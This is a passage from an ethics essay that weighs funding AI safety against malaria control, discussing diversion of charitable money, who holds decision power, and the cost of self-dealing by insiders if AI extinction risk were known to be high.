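If everyone knew that the risk of extinction from AI was 10 percent and that $1 billion would cut it to 9.9 percent, the diversion complaint would fail, because on the earlier figures AI safety would save extremely poor people more cheaply than nets. But even if the risk were known to be high, the money would still do more good in malaria control if nobody knew how to reduce that risk, as Davis suspects.

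If AI poses an urgent threat to the poor, philanthropists could fund AI safety before paying what they owe the poor, just as someone may spend money owed to a creditor on putting out a fire in the creditor's house. They would still owe the debt afterwards. The AI companies that create the risk should pay to reduce it before philanthropists do.

The complaint about power would become more serious, because who makes a decision matters more when everyone's life depends on it. Donors might have to act until governments did, but if everyone recognised the danger, governments would have a strong reason to take over and to involve poor countries in the decisions.

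Self-dealing would also do far more harm if the risk were known to be 10 percent. If insiders wasted a tenth of Coefficient Giving's $490 million, the expected loss would be about 390,000 lives, compared with about 3,900 on the baseline figures.
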